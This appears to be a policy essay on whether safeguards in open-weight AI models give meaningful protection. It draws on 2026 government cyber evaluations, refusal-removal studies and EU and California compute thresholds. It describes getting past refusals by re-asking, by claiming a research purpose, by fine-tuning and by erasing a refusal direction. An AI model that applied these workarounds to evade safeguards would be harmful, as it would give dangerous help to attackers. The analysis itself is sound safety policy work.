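Open models improved quickly in 2026. In July, the UK and US government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and compared it with GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model most capable at hacking a month earlier (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working attacks on known browser flaws, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2.

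In December, Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, which solved 65.4% of the company's own software tasks. GPT-5.5, a closed model, solved 55.3% of the same tasks, and its jump in hacking ability was one of the largest the UK institute had seen by April. Programming and hacking skills partly overlap, so a developer comparing a new model with the best open one would now have a much higher baseline than OpenAI had in 2025.

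A developer could also compare a model with what people can find without any AI. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes a pilot study in which the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism compared models' answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. Of 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer that went beyond public information about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. This baseline doesn't rise when another company releases a model, unless the model's answers end up on the web. But it also doesn't account for the help attackers can already get by downloading other models.

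### How developers and governments tested the releases of 2026

Thinking Machines tested Inkling in a similar way to OpenAI. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of its two models to comply with harmful requests. Those versions gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and remained comparable to existing open models. The company's account gives no scores for them and doesn't mention any further training in biology and hacking, which OpenAI did carry out.

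Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling would make dangerous abilities easier to use, for instance because it can handle images and sound. It called a finding that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient".

UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They tested only the model's hacking ability and left its safeguards in place. The safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks, so the testers did not need to remove them. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network with no active defenders. It remained unknown whether anyone could make the model more dangerous by retraining it.

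Other models also have weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again. Tamper resistance hardly matters for safeguards like these, because an attacker doesn't need to tamper with them.

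### The case for friction

Casper and colleagues want developers to make safety constraints onerous to remove. The added difficulty would mainly stop people who have little skill or only a passing interest in causing harm. Someone who asks for a weapon recipe on impulse, for example, may give up after a refusal. It also helps people who mean no harm and would never look for a way around the constraints.

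The main objection to counting a delay as meaningful protection is that once one skilled person has removed the constraints, others can copy the modified model. Casper and colleagues give an example from image generation, where modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A very large model presents some extra difficulty, because few people own the hardware to run it. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". The barrier disappears once somebody offers a version without the safety constraints as an online service in a country that tolerates it.

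Rewording a request takes even less effort than finding a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. In the pilot study, models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the same requests gave research as the purpose. The effort needed to change the weights is therefore a poor measure of how well a model resists a novice who is willing to lie.

The objection is strongest when it concerns people who want harmful answers. It doesn't apply to accidental removal of safety constraints, because a company adapting a model for its customers gains nothing from a copy without those constraints and will normally start from the original.

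### Time for defenders

Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which AISI describes as "a preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model.

That delay comes from the closed companies' lead, since the safeguards in open models add almost nothing. A safeguard that took six months to defeat could extend the delay to 10 to 13 months, but only if no other company released an equally capable model without such a safeguard in the meantime.

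Thinking Machines wants developers to give defenders time by widening access in stages. A developer might begin with a monitored service for a few users, let vetted defenders and researchers fine-tune the model on its servers, then open the service to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. The company acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every expansion of access also lets more people misuse them.

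It would be too strict to say that a delay counts only if defenders use it. In a simple model:

harm avoided = (yearly harm × years of delay) + (yearly reduction from preparation × years afterwards)

Suppose a model would lead to 12 serious attacks a year and a safeguard blocks them for half a year. The delay prevents six attacks even if defenders do nothing. If defenders use the time to prepare and cut the rate from 12 to 8 a year for the next three years, they prevent another 12. The preparation prevents more attacks in this example, but the first six still count unless the attackers carry them out half a year later.

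How long a delay must be to be useful also depends on the harm. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, so a delay of a few months is valuable against hacking. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer, so the same delay would give little protection against a new biological weapon.

### False assurance

A weak safeguard could do more harm than none if it led a developer to publish a dangerous model, or a customer to skip its own tests. *Guardrails Under Test* shows how test results can make a model look safer than it is. The models in the pilot study fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of the answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. A test that searched only for refusal wording would count many of these answers as safe.

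Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that standard tests often miss the damage well-meaning users do to a model's safety by fine-tuning it. In Qi and colleagues' example, a company adapts a model as a school tutor and trusts the original refusals. That company would be worse off than one that knew it had to build its own refusals.

But removing the safeguard wouldn't be a good remedy, because the harm comes from what people believe about it, and a developer can correct that belief by publishing how the model behaves without it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse, but still based its release decision on a version that didn't refuse. *Guardrails Under Test* itself argues for refusals that nobody can remove without destroying the abilities that make the model worth taking.

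### A criterion

Much of this disagreement comes from talking about protection without specifying who it is meant to stop. A more precise claim names an attacker, a harm and a period of time. Protection is meaningful if, throughout that period:

attacker's lowest cost of getting the blocked help > the most that attacker can or will pay

Cost includes time, skill, training material and the risk of getting caught as well as money. A developer who makes this claim relies on four premises:

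1. The attacker needs the blocked help to cause the harm.
2. The developer has considered the ways around the safeguard, such as rewording the request, downloading a stripped copy or using another model.
3. The lowest cost will stay above the attacker's limit for the whole period, even as people publish new methods.
4. The developer has a realistic idea of that limit.

The third premise is the hardest to support. An untested attack may take less effort than the tested ones, and once someone publishes a copy of the model with its constraints removed, others can download it. A claim of protection therefore needs an expiry date, and the developer has to withdraw it early if an easier method appears.

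The fourth premise involves both an attacker's ability and their willingness to remove a safeguard, and the lower of the two limits how much effort they make. A wealthy person may be able to spend $1 million but give up after an hour, while a committed group may be willing to spend far more than it has.

### An accident, a novice and a state

Suppose first that a company fine-tunes an open model to answer questions about its products. It isn't trying to remove the model's refusals, but its ordinary training may weaken them anyway. The relevant measure of protection is how much harmless training the safeguard survives. Ordinary refusal training does poorly by this measure, since a single pass through everyday examples weakened it in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

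Still, this is the easiest case for a developer to handle. Stripped copies and adaptive attacks don't matter here, and testers can try common kinds of harmless training on the model in advance. The protection has to last as long as companies keep adapting the model, which may be several years. A company can also repeat the safety tests after its own training and fix any problems it finds.

The second case is a novice who wants help with a biological weapon and can spend a few weeks and a few thousand dollars. Refusals alone don't protect against this person if a stripped copy is available, because downloading it costs almost nothing. Much can depend on those refusals. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss went from zero to above the level of experts on the long-form questions after retraining removed them. But the retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures,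 a skill a novice would badly need.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model could protect against novices for a while, because someone without training in biology or machine learning probably couldn't restore it. The protection ends when a specialist publishes a retrained copy or another company releases an equally capable model that has the knowledge. A developer could plausibly claim this protection for some months but would have to keep watching for both events. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini suggests that a minimal filter isn't enough.

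The last case is a state with its own AI researchers, biologists and intelligence service. It can pay for any attack that OpenAI simulated and many that cost more. It may also be able to train a comparable model. If its scientists can do the work without a model, the first premise fails, however strong the safeguard is. Wallace and colleagues excluded such a state by assuming that the attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

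A safeguard in published weights therefore can't offer meaningful protection against a leading state. The release may add little to what that state can already do, unless the model is better than anything it has. In that case, the developer can protect the capability only by keeping the weights private and guarding them against theft. Smaller states fall between these extremes, because some have the money but not the specialists, and a published copy gives them the specialists' work for free.

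### Figures in the law

Legislators have set numerical thresholds for changes to a model, mainly to decide who is responsible for the result. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Fine-tuning such a model would have produced a new regulated model only if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million.

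Removing a safeguard takes far less computation than that. By the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold only after 5 trillion tokens, more than 16,000 times the text that O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack. Even the attacker in OpenAI's test, with a budget in the millions, would have spent less than $10 million.

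A cheaper change would have left the altered copy a "derivative" of the original model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, derivatives included fine-tuned copies and copies modified in other ways. A California Assembly analysis defines fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". Erasing a refusal direction involves no such training, but the resulting model would still have been a derivative.

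*SB 1047* would have restricted the release of a model if the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would therefore have had to consider what others could easily turn the model into. The bill also contained a form of the added-risk argument, since a clause quoted in *Guide to SB 1047* excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources.

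The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify a general-purpose model take on a provider's duties under European Union rules only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If they can't find out or estimate the original amount, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* says the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

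For the filtered model with 6.9 billion weights, a third of the original computation would be about 600 times what the longest attack used. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that few current modifications are likely to reach the threshold. It also describes the underlying question as whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, judged case by case. Removing refusals might greatly change the risk with very little computation, so a threshold based on computation is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

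Above the threshold, most duties, such as documenting the added data, cover only the modification. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies a model with systemic risk to that extent has to meet all the obligations for such models and notify the Commission.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply with the law, advises them to take core safety measures before releasing any general-purpose model, open or closed. Developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, so the code, as described by Özcan and colleagues, encourages them to add safeguards beforehand, document the model clearly and warn those who build on it. Özcan and colleagues do not mention any minimum effort that removing a safeguard should take.

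A June 2026 US executive order told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified test of their hacking abilities. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that the order classifies models as high-risk based on their capabilities. The paper proposes that, before publishing a model's weights, developers also test how well its refusals resist removal, and that companies running open models for others have legal obligations too. Those obligations could affect a novice who relies on a hosting company to run a large model, but would do little about a group that rents its own servers.
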